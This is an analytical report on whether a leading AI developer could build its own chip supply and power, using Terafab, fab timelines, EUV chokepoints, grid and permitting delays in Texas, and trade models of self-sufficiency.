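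Engineers can't work out in advance which of several thousand machine settings will cause defects, because the steps affect one another. Instead, they run wafers, find the chips that fail, cut some of them open, change the settings and run more wafers. A wafer usually spends a day to a day and a half on each patterned layer, so 80 layers take roughly three to four months. A fab can rush a few urgent wafers through in perhaps half that time. It can also test a short sequence of steps separately, though some faults appear only when the chip is complete. A fab can try hundreds of variations at once, but if each full round has to wait for the results of the last, it can run only three or four rounds a year.

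### Terafab's price and timetable

Musk presented Terafab in March 2026 as the only way to get enough chips for Tesla's cars and robots and for SpaceX's planned orbital data centers. A filing made public in May put the initial investment at $55 billion and the total at up to $119 billion, according to a news report reposted by Nenni in *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports that in August the companies chose a site in Grimes County, Texas, and announced a smaller first phase of $16.8 billion. Tesla is also building a research fab near Austin for about $3 billion, with capacity for a few thousand wafers a month.

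A leading AI project could afford the first phase, which costs little more than the $15 billion a year that Anthropic first agreed to pay SpaceX for rented computing power. The full plan would cost far more. Tom's Hardware reports in *Elon Musk's Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* that Terafab has told equipment makers it wants to process a million wafers a month after 2032, about 700,000 of them for memory. The brokerage Bernstein assumes that a fab for 50,000 wafers a month costs $35 billion, which Tom's Hardware thinks is too low for advanced processors. Even at Bernstein's price, factories for the other 300,000 wafers a month would cost $210 billion, well above the highest figure in the filing. At that price, $16.8 billion would pay for a capacity of at most 24,000 wafers a month.

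*马斯克的Terafab被传“进度赶不上雄心” 或需英特尔工厂救急代工* (史, 2026) reports that the joint venture is paying to license 14A, Intel's next generation of chip technology, rather than inventing its own manufacturing process, and that Intel's staff are helping it choose machines. TSMC confirmed in October that it was also in talks with Terafab, but *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC would insist on controlling any fab. Musk has ruled that out, though he might lease part of the site to TSMC. He has therefore put control of the fab ahead of access to the best available technology. Intel plans volume production with 14A in the second half of 2028, and TSMC plans to start on a more advanced process in late 2029, before Terafab's main plant is likely to be running at full speed.

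The most detailed independent timetable comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. It expects the first phase in Grimes County to take 20 months to build, 17 months to equip and 6 months to ramp up, according to Tom's Hardware in *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV chipmaking tool* (2026). The plant would start operating in late 2029 and reach volume production by mid-2030. Counting back 43 months from mid-2030 puts the start of construction in about November 2026, which fits construction data cited by Origo in *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Those data list the first phase among projects that began in October.

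Musk's dates are much earlier. On SpaceX's October earnings call, he predicted a first test chip from the research fab in May or June 2027 and volume production in Grimes County in the third or fourth quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). The research fab may already be behind schedule. Tesla began work on it in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis allows 15 months for the building and six for the equipment, so the fab would process its first wafers around January 2028.

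The first EUV lithography machine from ASML will probably arrive before the fab can use it. Tom's Hardware, citing the journalist Tim Culpan, expected delivery in mid-2027. According to a later report in The Information, summarised by Prior (2026) in *Terafab Delays Prompt Tesla (NASDAQ*, delivery has slipped from the end of 2026 to early 2027 because the test line isn't ready. Although the dates differ, both reports identify the building as the bottleneck, at least for a single machine.

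Tesla has discussed having Intel make its AI chips in Intel's own factories if Terafab falls further behind. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Plan B?* notes that neither company has announced a contract. For the next few years, SpaceX will buy its chips from outside suppliers. It plans to bring 440,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips online by mid-2027. Tesla has a $16.5 billion agreement with Samsung that runs until 2033.

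### Three other attempts

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in April 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2024. Construction to volume production took about three and a half years, almost exactly the time SemiAnalysis allows for Terafab. TSMC had more experience than any other company and was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan. Its delays came largely from a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The Arizona fab's yields soon matched those in Taiwan, so TSMC had evidently transferred its expertise. A company without that expertise would probably find it harder to build a fab.

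Rapidus, founded in 2022 with heavy backing from the Japanese government, is a closer parallel because it too is new to chip making and uses another company's process, IBM's. It broke ground in September 2023 and had a prototype of its most advanced transistor 22 months later, in July 2025. The prototype is little evidence of yield, which Rapidus has yet to show at scale. The company aims for volume production in 2027 and has put the cost of getting there at about ¥5 trillion, or roughly $32 billion. By July 2026 it still had no customer committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). An AI project with its own fab wouldn't have this problem, since it would be its own customer.

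China has tried to make advanced chips without the best foreign machines. Since about 2022, SMIC, its leading chip maker, has produced chips roughly comparable to those TSMC made in 2018. SMIC has no EUV machines because Dutch export licensing rules prevent it from buying them. It instead prints fine patterns with older ASML equipment by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and creates more opportunities for defects.

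| Project | Construction began | Volume production | Cost | Wafers a month | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | April 2021 | End of 2024 | $12 billion in the first plan, later much more | 20,000 in the first plan | Foreign machines; TSMC's own process |
| Rapidus, Japan | September 2023 | 2027 (target) | About $32 billion | 25,000 (planned) | IBM's process; ASML's EUV machines |
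| SMIC, advanced chips | Converted existing fabs | Since about 2022 | Not public | Not public | Older foreign machines |
| Terafab, first phase | About October 2026 | Mid-2030 (SemiAnalysis) | $16.8 billion | Not public | Intel's process; foreign machines |

China is also trying to build an EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year after about six years of work. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to chips on the market, so 2030 would be very fast. But the Chinese team knew the design worked, included people who had built it before, reportedly used parts from older ASML machines, and had the resources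 of a large state. If it succeeds in 2030, replacing this one supplier will have taken more than ten years.

### Which months AI labour could save

Abundant AI labour could help most with work done on computers, such as designing the chip, planning the factory's pipes and cables, choosing machine settings and searching millions of measurements for the cause of a fault. Terafab hopes to shorten a design cycle of six to nine months to a few weeks by making its own photomasks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and packaging and testing chips on the same site, according to 聯合新聞網's *馬斯克晶圓雄心！傳Terafab向ASML提出採購100台EUV、價值400億美元*. IT之家 reports in *马斯克半导体工厂 Terafab 规划曝光，存储芯片产能直接对标三星* that Terafab also plans about ten test chips a year.

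Under that plan, more AI engineers could learn more from each test chip, but they couldn't get results back from the fab sooner. Ten test chips a year means starting a new one about every five weeks. If each spends three months in the fab, the engineers must start the next two before they have seen how the first one turned out.

AI labour would also be of little direct help with pouring concrete, operating cranes or making deliveries. Exyte, a company that builds fabs, estimates that a large one takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour and holds about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gas, water and other supplies, according to damnang2's sceptical blog post *Terafab is bullshit*. Technicians have to make and check these roughly 100,000 connections by hand.

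SemiAnalysis's forecast gives a rough idea of how much time this would leave. The table below assumes that a fifth of the building time, 35% of the equipping time and half of the ramp is spent waiting for someone to design, plan, coordinate or diagnose something. Nobody has measured these shares, and they are meant to err on the high side, which favors AI. The table shows how many months would remain if AI eliminated half or all of that waiting.

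| Stage | SemiAnalysis forecast | Waiting for thought | AI removes half the waiting | AI removes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 20 months | 20% | 18 | 16 |
| Equipping | 17 months | 35% | 14 | 11 |
| Ramping up | 6 months | 50% | 4.5 | 3 |
| Total | 43 months | | about 37 | 30 |

On these assumptions, unlimited AI engineers would bring volume production forward from mid-2030 to some time between May and December 2029. The ramp can't shrink much below three months because making one wafer takes about that long.

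AI could also speed up the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that constant instruction from AI could make manual workers twice as productive. If that halved the remaining building time, the total would fall to 22 months and production would start around September 2028. Musk's target therefore requires the people building a factory now to work about as fast as they would under the most optimistic assumptions about highly capable AI.

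The baseline could just as easily be too short. Exyte says a fab takes 19 months to build in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, so SemiAnalysis is expecting a Texas site to be built almost as fast as one in Taiwan. If the American figure covers the same work, the baseline rises from 43 months to 61, and the same savings from AI reduce it to between 44 and 53. A project that started today with AI engineers of unlimited skill, but ordinary construction workers and willing suppliers, should therefore expect to wait between two and a half and four and a half years.

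The six-month ramp also relies on Intel. By late 2029 Intel should have been making 14A chips in volume for more than a year, and Terafab would start with settings that Intel found by trial and error. If a project had no such partner and needed, say, 20 full rounds of trial and error to develop a process, the rounds alone would take five years at three months each. AI that learned twice as much from each round could cut this to two and a half years, and rushing the wafers through might halve it again. The project could run some of these rounds in a research fab while it built the main plant, as Terafab intends to do.

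These waits are long by the standards of the software view. The world's AI computing power grows about 20-fold in 30 months at the pace Epoch AI estimates. A project that keeps buying chips while it builds can share in that growth, but it has to stay on good terms with its suppliers until the fab works.

### A fab of one's own and a supply chain of one's own

A finished Terafab would replace TSMC but few other outside suppliers. Its main machines would come from ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Tesla and SpaceX are also talking to about ten South Korean equipment makers. The fab would need blank wafers, gases, photoresists and chip design software from the same few companies that supply TSMC. The two companies have hired many of the project's roughly 300 people from TSMC and Intel.

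Owning a fab could even make a developer easier to pressure. A developer that orders its own EUV machines is ASML's customer, so ASML or the Dutch government could deny machines to only that developer, whereas ASML can't single out a developer that gets its chips through TSMC. Intel has similar leverage over Terafab as long as Terafab depends on Intel's licence and engineers.

Terafab told ASML in the summer of 2026 that it might buy up to 100 machines between 2027 and 2030. 聯合新聞網 assumes they would all be EUV machines at about $400 million each, or $40 billion, but that is the price of the newest model, and older EUV machines cost roughly half as much. ASML sold about 50 EUV machines a year from 2023 to 2025. The full order would average 25 a year, half of that output. 史 reports that ASML has left most of this demand out of its production forecasts because people inside the company consider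 the plan too ambitious. Terafab will also compete with other buyers, as SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, counts nearly 89 fabs planned or under construction for 2026 to 2030 (Han, 2026, *89 fabs by 2030, 50 more by 2035*).

ASML can't make more EUV machines on its own, because it depends on suppliers. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. A powerful laser, made by the German company Trumpf, produces the machine's light by hitting droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The light then travels through a vacuum between mirrors from Zeiss, another German company and the only one that makes them to the necessary precision. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Zeiss developed many of the special machines it uses to polish and measure the mirrors. A project that wanted to replace ASML would also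 have to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and some of the companies that supply them.

Changes to chipmaking equipment are slow even when the leading companies cooperate. In September 2026, ASML and TSMC announced that they would replace the 6-inch photomask, a standard for decades, with a 12-inch one for the newest EUV machines. They plan to have a pilot line by 2031 and full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*). A company that builds everything itself could skip some of the negotiation between firms, which may well account for part of those seven years. It would still have to make new masks, inspection machines and handling equipment, and test whether they all work together.

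Materials are cheaper than machines, but their supply is sometimes just as concentrated. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and much of the world's supply comes from two mines near Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Both closed for a time after a hurricane in 2024. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the blank plates for EUV photomasks. Another, Ajinomoto, makes almost all of a particular insulating film used in packaging processors. An AI project could stockpile many such materials because it needs so little of them, but not photoresists, which spoil within months. AI chemists might find substitutes, but a fab that changes a material has to run wafers again to check its yield.

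### Memory

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Intel's 14A process doesn't help with that. Memory chips store data as electric charge in billions of tiny capacitors, which takes different machines and expertise. Stacking the chips adds another source of faults. If each chip in a stack of 12 has a 99% chance of being good and properly bonded, 89% of the stacks work, but at 95% only 54% do.

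The memory shortage also affects phones and computers, because every additional AI chip takes memory supply away from them. High-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory for the same amount of data. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body, forecasts that chip sales will rise 90% in 2026 to $1.5 trillion, according to 오 in *머스크 반도체 공장 '테라팹' 본격 시동...日 장비업체에 발주 타진*. Factories can't nearly double their output in a year, so much of that increase must come from higher prices.

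Terafab plans to make its own memory, but its target of 700,000 wafers a month is about as large as Samsung's entire estimated capacity for DRAM, the category that includes both ordinary and high-bandwidth memory. TechInsights' *Terafab's Memory Wall* (2026) called memory the key open question about the project and compared two options, partnering with the three established makers and developing the technology in-house. By December Terafab was looking for partners, but it is unclear whether any had agreed. The three makers would be helping a future competitor, although a large enough payment or a guaranteed share of the output could persuade one of them. If the shortage ends before Terafab's main plant opens, the project would find a partner more easily but would also need one less.

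### What would show the time shrinking

The first test is whether the Austin research fab produces a working test chip by June 2027, which would beat SemiAnalysis's timetable by more than half a year. Musk expects this chip to contain only a simple memory circuit that chip makers use to practise a new process, so a working chip would be evidence that the machines and the people can work together, but not much evidence about the yield of a large processor. It would also matter whether the fab used its own EUV machine or had Intel print the difficult layers.

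The date to watch in Grimes County is when the first machines move in, which SemiAnalysis expects in mid-2028. Under Musk's schedule, the plant would be in volume production only a few months later. To meet that schedule, the building would need to be ready for machines by about the end of 2027, even if equipping it took half as long as SemiAnalysis forecasts.

The best evidence that AI labour was speeding up a fab's progress would be a drop in the number of wafers and rounds of trial needed to reach a given defect rate. Intel's own 14A factories offer a comparison, since Intel will be learning the same process there first. If Terafab or anyone else reached 0.1 defects per square centimetre in half as many rounds, AI engineers would be a plausible explanation. Cutting the time a wafer spends in the fab from three months to one would matter even more, because it would speed up every later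 improvement.

None of these would show that a project was close to having its own supply chain. For that, someone other than ASML would have to build an EUV machine that prints working chips, and someone other than Zeiss would have to make mirrors good enough for it. The Chinese prototype will most likely do this first. If it makes working chips by 2028 instead of 2030, the hardest step in the chain will have proved easier to copy than most of the industry believed.

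## Whether electricity and grid access limit a single project

A leading AI project needs electricity to run its chips, whether it buys them or makes them itself. Gas, sunlight, wind and uranium can all generate electricity, so no power company has a position like ASML's. But a shortage of electricity can slow a project's growth, and a power failure immediately stops the chips it already has.

### How much power one project needs

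Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A site that draws one gigawatt (GW) all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). OpenAI's data centers, with 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, could use at most 16.6 TWh a year. The world's data centers used about 485 TWh in 2025, which is an average of 55 GW and less than 2% of the world's electricity.

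One project needs only a small share of a large country's generating capacity. American power plants can produce roughly 1,300 GW, so OpenAI's 1.9 GW was about 0.15% of that. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts all the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in late 2025, close to New York State's peak demand.

However, OpenAI had only 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, and it forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) projected that a single training run would need 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, based on work with the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts 4–16 GW for the largest run in 2030.

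| Date | What needs the power | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | All of OpenAI's data centers, or all of Anthropic's | 5–6 GW each |
| End of 2027 | All of OpenAI's data centers | About 12 GW |
| 2028 | One Anthropic training run | 5 GW |
| 2029 | OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States | More than 9 GW |
| 2030 | The largest training run by any developer | 4–16 GW |

Growth from 1.9 GW to 12 GW in two years is about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would need 30 GW at the end of 2028 and nearly 190 GW at the end of 2030, about a seventh of today's American capacity. RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a forecast of just over 50 GW for all AI in the United States by 2030. OpenAI's growth must therefore slow well before then, or the country must build power plants much faster than forecasters expect.

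National forecasts are uncertain. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) gives American data center use as about 183 TWh in 2024 and compares estimates of future use. One estimate is 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, while another is only 426 TWh in 2030. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* describes an EPRI scenario, the most aggressive of three, in which data centers use 17% of the country's electricity by 2030.

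The demand is also concentrated in a few places. In September 2026, the largest AI data center by power was SpaceX's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it by November with 1,037 MW. Cooling and other overheads typically add another 20% to 40% at peak. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

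The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace it would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028, but the largest site Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2.3 GW by then. Anthropic's 5 GW training run would therefore have to be split between sites. Epoch has illustrated how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10 GW run, so a project could look for twelve grid connections of about 830 MW each rather than a single 10 GW connection.

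### Waiting for a connection

A country can have plenty of power plants and still be unable to supply a new site because the lines between them are full or the local equipment is too small. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, in Works in Progress, argues that the main obstacle is connecting data centers and new power plants to the grid rather than a shortage of energy.

Building a site starts with land and permits. Anthropic counts six main types of federal, state and local permits for land use and the environment. Some take years, while China usually issues construction permits in three to six months. The grid operator then studies how the new site would change the flow of electricity and whether the grid needs upgrading. The site also needs transformers, which lower the voltage of the electricity from long-distance lines. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) reports that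 buyers now wait four or five years for transformers.

| Step | Recent waiting time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Permits | Months to several years |
| Connecting a new power plant to the grid | 55 months at the median, up from under 20 in 2005 |
| A new transmission line | More than 10 years on average |
| Transformers | 4–5 years, up from 24–30 months |
| Large gas turbines | Several years |
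| Building a gigawatt-scale data center | Up to 2 years |

The grid connection figure is for power plants. A data center joins the grid as a customer, and its wait depends heavily on the local utility. The waits also overlap, because a developer can order transformers and request a connection while it applies for permits. If permits take one year, construction two and the connection five, the building is ready after three years and then stands idle for two.

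Leaving chips idle costs far more than powering them. With the mix of chips in OpenAI's fleet, 1 GW runs about 900,000 H100e, which would rent for roughly $12 billion a year at $1.50 per H100e-hour. The electricity costs only about $0.7 billion at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A developer could pay three times the normal price for electricity and still come out ahead if that got its chips running two months sooner.

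Some sites could connect earlier by using less power at busy times. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, cites a Duke University estimate that the grid could take about 100 GW of new demand without new power plants or lines if new users cut their consumption during the few hours a year when the grid is most strained. Batteries would let a data center do this without stopping its chips. Four hours of storage for a 1 GW site would cost about $0.8 billion at $200 per kilowatt-hour. Developers can also move some customer requests to other regions, as eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* notes, but a large training run is harder to move.

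### Generating power on site

Many developers no longer want to wait for a grid connection. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plants reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power plants. Most of these plants will burn gas at first.

Orders for large gas turbines face a multiyear backlog, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. Developers avoid the wait by installing many smaller machines. In Shackelford County, Texas, the power company VoltaGrid has a permit for 210 gas engines totaling 709 MW to supply a campus for OpenAI, and has applied to replace it with one for 620 engines totaling 2.6 GW. SpaceX is installing 35 mobile turbines totaling about 750 MW near Brownsville, Texas, and plans to replace them later with eight large ones from GE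 Vernova. Small machines come from more manufacturers, including Germany's Everllence, but they usually burn more fuel for the same electricity.

These plants need air pollution permits, but that requirement is a weak control over a developer willing to start without them, as SpaceX has repeatedly done. In Memphis, its AI business, then called xAI, brought in up to 35 turbines for Colossus 1 and argued that temporary machines needed no permit. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025, after many had been running for months and the civil rights group NAACP had threatened to sue. For Colossus 2, the company put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators accepted that temporary turbines could run without a permit. Satellite images show that SpaceX began installing turbines near Brownsville before Texas issued its permit, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just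 Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*.

Other projects are more exposed. Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic south of Dallas with no utility connection. The campus is planned for 1.6 GW, but Nexus has a permit for only about 490 MW. Construction is well under way while Nexus's application for a second permit is pending.

Solar power avoids the turbine backlog and the gas pipeline. Panels in Texas produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so a 1 GW site would need about 5 GW of panels, plus batteries for the night. If panels cost $1.20 per watt installed and the site had 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour, the total would be just under $10 billion. That is expensive for a power plant but less than a year's rent for the chips. The panels would cover more than 100 square kilometres, and the site would still need backup power for several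 cloudy days in a row. Chinese companies make most of the world's panels and batteries, so the project would have to buy from them or from scarcer suppliers elsewhere.

Nuclear power takes longer to add. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about a decade to build and cost more than $30 billion for 2.2 GW. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but few are fit to restart. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, about 0.8 GW, which its owner hopes to restart in 2027.

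SpaceX and Google also want to put data centers in orbit, where sunlight can be almost constant. A 1 GW data center there would need nearly 3 square kilometres of solar panels. It would also need about 1 square kilometre of radiators, because in a vacuum it can shed heat only by radiating it as infrared light. Musk has suggested that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts per tonne. At that rate, a 1 GW data center would weigh 10,000 tonnes and take 100 launches of 100 tonnes each. Launching it would cost $15 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, or $2 billion at the $200 a kilogram that Google's researchers think is possible by the mid-2030s. Google plans to launch two test satellites in 2027, so orbit is unlikely to supply much computing power this decade.

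| Source | Time to first power | Rough cost of 1 GW | Main new dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas engines and mobile turbines | Months after delivery | $2–3 billion, plus fuel | Gas pipeline, air permit |
| Large gas turbines | Several years | $2–3 billion, plus fuel | Turbine maker, gas pipeline, air permit |
| Solar panels and batteries | 1–2 years once permitted | About $10 billion | Land, mostly Chinese equipment |
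| New nuclear reactor | About 10 years | About $15 billion | Reactor builder, regulator, fuel supplier |
| Orbit | Probably the 2030s at this scale | $2–15 billion for launch alone | Launch company |

Putting data centers in orbit would make most AI developers depend on SpaceX instead of a local utility. SpaceX launches more satellites than anyone else and owns a competing AI developer. SpaceX itself would have one fewer outside supplier.

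### Texas stops approving data centers

Texas attracted many data center projects partly because developers could build there quickly. By August 2026, companies had asked to connect about 474 GW of new load to its main grid, five times the grid's record peak demand. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of these projects on August 3. The same day, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first joint study of large new users, called Batch Zero, and stopped letting data centers of 75 MW or more start drawing power.

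Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) describes three exemptions from the pause: data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, sites that generated their own power without a grid connection, and parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero Process* (2026), advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting without ERCOT.

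The exemption for self-powered sites became much less useful within seven weeks. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator, TCEQ, to stop issuing permits to data centers, so a developer without an air permit could no longer get one for a new gas plant. Some permitting continued at first. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) reports that two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. TCEQ said it had suspended the permits, and it shut down its automated filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

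Abbott lost re-election on November 3. Ten days later, his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centers affect nearby communities, and by November 16 TCEQ was issuing permits again. Cleanview counted 2.9 GW of new on-site gas plants approved within days, including SpaceX's. These approvals brought the permitted total to 24 GW, of which only about 3 GW was operating or under construction.

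The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* points out that Texas had ended only its permit pause, although some news reports said the state had lifted its freeze on data centers. The Review found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT's reports on the audit were due on December 10, with a public meeting a week later. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new pause until the state legislature passes stricter rules.

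Few of the 474 GW were likely to become data centers. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded more than 300 GW from Batch Zero. The top tier alone equals almost three-quarters of the state's record peak demand. Developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to enter the study. For a 1 GW site, that is only $50 million, or about what its chips would rent for in a day and a half.

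The audit required developers to report their water use, tax breaks, effects on nearby residents and ownership, according to Mondaq's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement For Data Center Projects, Delaying ERCOT Interconnection Reviews* (2026). Texas could thus use its control over grid connections to demand information that had little to do with electricity. New York had already halted new data center approvals in July for up to a year, according to Utility Dive. Neither state's pause switched off chips that were already running. If a 1 GW site were a year late, a project that planned to have 12 GW would be about 8% short, which is a modest setback unless more states impose pauses.

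### Slower growth or a sudden stop

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, which supports this claim to some extent. But Epoch has argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, and the growth of the leading developers supports that view. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 despite long waits for connections and equipment.

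China's abundant electricity has not made up for its shortage of good chips. Anthropic says that China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with several dozen in the United States, though much of China's was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's large AI site in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% as much computing capacity as Colossus 2.

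A general shortage also gives nobody much leverage over a leading AI project, because it slows the project's American rivals too and the richest developer can pay the most to avoid it. But the substitutes are limited. If Texas developers built every gas plant that has a permit or may soon get one, up to 34 GW in total, they could raise the state's gas consumption by around 40%. Gas and pipeline space might then run short next.

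Substitutes for grid power take months or years to install, so they are of little help if a running site loses power. The project's main protection is having many sites. If Anthropic had 5–6 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2026, New Carlisle would be a little under a fifth of it, so losing that site's connection would hurt the company but not stop it. American utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike, so a utility that cut off a single developer without a technical reason would face a legal fight. A government could cut off more sites at once, and a 2025 Texas law already lets ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, disconnect large new data centers in an emergency.

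Leaving the grid can make a site easier to shut down. A grid draws on hundreds of power plants, whereas an isolated gas plant may depend on one pipeline. A 1 GW gas plant burns about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day, so a site can store only a little of what it needs. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, and solar panels need no fuel, so either would give a project much more independence. But most developers are choosing gas because they can get it sooner.

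Anthropic's campus south of Dallas will test how much control a state has over a single AI project. Cleanview sees no way for the second permit to arrive before Hinojosa takes office in January 2027. If she refuses it, Anthropic could accept less than a third of the power it planned for, or rent elsewhere. If it finds another gigawatt within a few months, the refusal will mainly have cost it money.

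## What history shows about self-sufficient companies and countries

A leading AI project that wanted to stop relying on outside suppliers would have to make things that thousands of companies now make for one another. Companies and countries have tried to become self-sufficient before, usually with fewer products to replace, and economists have measured what some countries lost by not trading.

### Why specialists outproduce the self-sufficient

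In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men, each doing one or two steps, made about 48,000 pins a day. He doubted that an untrained man working alone could make 20. Specialists improve with practice, lose no time changing tasks and can use machines that would be too expensive for occasional jobs. But ten pin makers need customers for 48,000 pins a day, so the size of the market limits how far people can specialise.

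Stigler (1951), in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, explained when companies make their own inputs. Some steps in production get cheaper with scale, so a company does better to leave them to a specialist that serves the whole industry. A young industry is too small to keep such a specialist in business, so its companies have to make their own materials and equipment, as the early cotton mills did when they built looms in their own machine shops. Specialists take over these jobs as the industry grows, and the surviving companies take them back if it declines.

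Stigler had little evidence for his prediction. Among American manufacturers with several factories, the share in which one factory supplied another fell from 13% in 1919 to 10% in 1937. *Market size and vertical integration* (Elberfeld, 2002) confirmed the prediction in a formal model for markets where new suppliers can enter freely and companies compete. Those conditions don't hold for EUV machines, which only ASML makes.

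Stigler also thought companies make their own inputs when they can't buy enough at a reasonable price. German steel companies bought coal mines to escape a coal cartel, and American manufacturers bought their suppliers in the 1940s to get around price controls and rationing. Musk makes a similar case for Terafab, saying that SpaceX and Tesla can't buy enough chips. A shortage can justify building a factory that a specialist would run better, but the company still owns it after the shortage ends.

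### Putting a number on the loss

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that several widely used models of trade give the same formula for the share of real income a country would lose by ending all trade:

Loss = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of a country's spending that goes to its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic products when trading gets more expensive. In 2000, the United States spent 93% of its money on its own products, so λ was 0.93. With ε = 5, a typical estimate, 0.93^(1/5) is 0.986, so the loss would be about 1.4%.

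| Share of spending on own products (λ) | Loss if ε = 2 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 29% | 13% | 7% |
| 10% | 68% | 37% | 21% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 37% |

An actor that made only 1% of what it used would therefore lose about 60% at ε = 5. At 3% growth, it would need about 31 years to recover. If its output doubled every year, it would need only 16 months, which supports Forethought's argument that a fast-growing economy might accept the loss. But this assumes the economy could grow as fast alone as it did while trading.

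The formula understates the loss when some imports are hard to replace. Suppose an economy devotes 1% of its spending to imported EUV machines and makes everything else itself. At ε = 5, losing them would cost it 0.2% of its income. If almost nothing can replace them and ε is 0.01, the loss is 63%. *The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) estimates that ending trade would cost the US 1.7% of its income if the economy is treated as a single industry, 4.4% with separate industries, and 8.3% when those industries also buy parts and materials from one another. It adds that a sudden break would cost more at first, because workers and equipment take time to move to new jobs.

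The formula is only an illustration when applied to a company. It assumes that a country's workers stay and can make some version of everything they used to import, whatever the cost. A company can hire people and buy factories, so in that respect it is better off than the formula suggests. But it is worse off if it is an AI developer that has never made a chip, because it can't make even expensive ones at first.

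### Japan opens and America closes

Japan allowed very little foreign trade for more than 200 years, until Western powers forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (Bernhofen and Brown, 2005) estimates how much more income Japan would have needed before the opening to afford what trade would have let it consume. The estimate, which values Japan's later imports and exports at the prices people paid before the opening, is at most 8–9% of GDP. Trade still changed the economy a great deal. Raw silk production more than doubled within ten years, and up to a fifth of the labour force moved out of cotton textiles.

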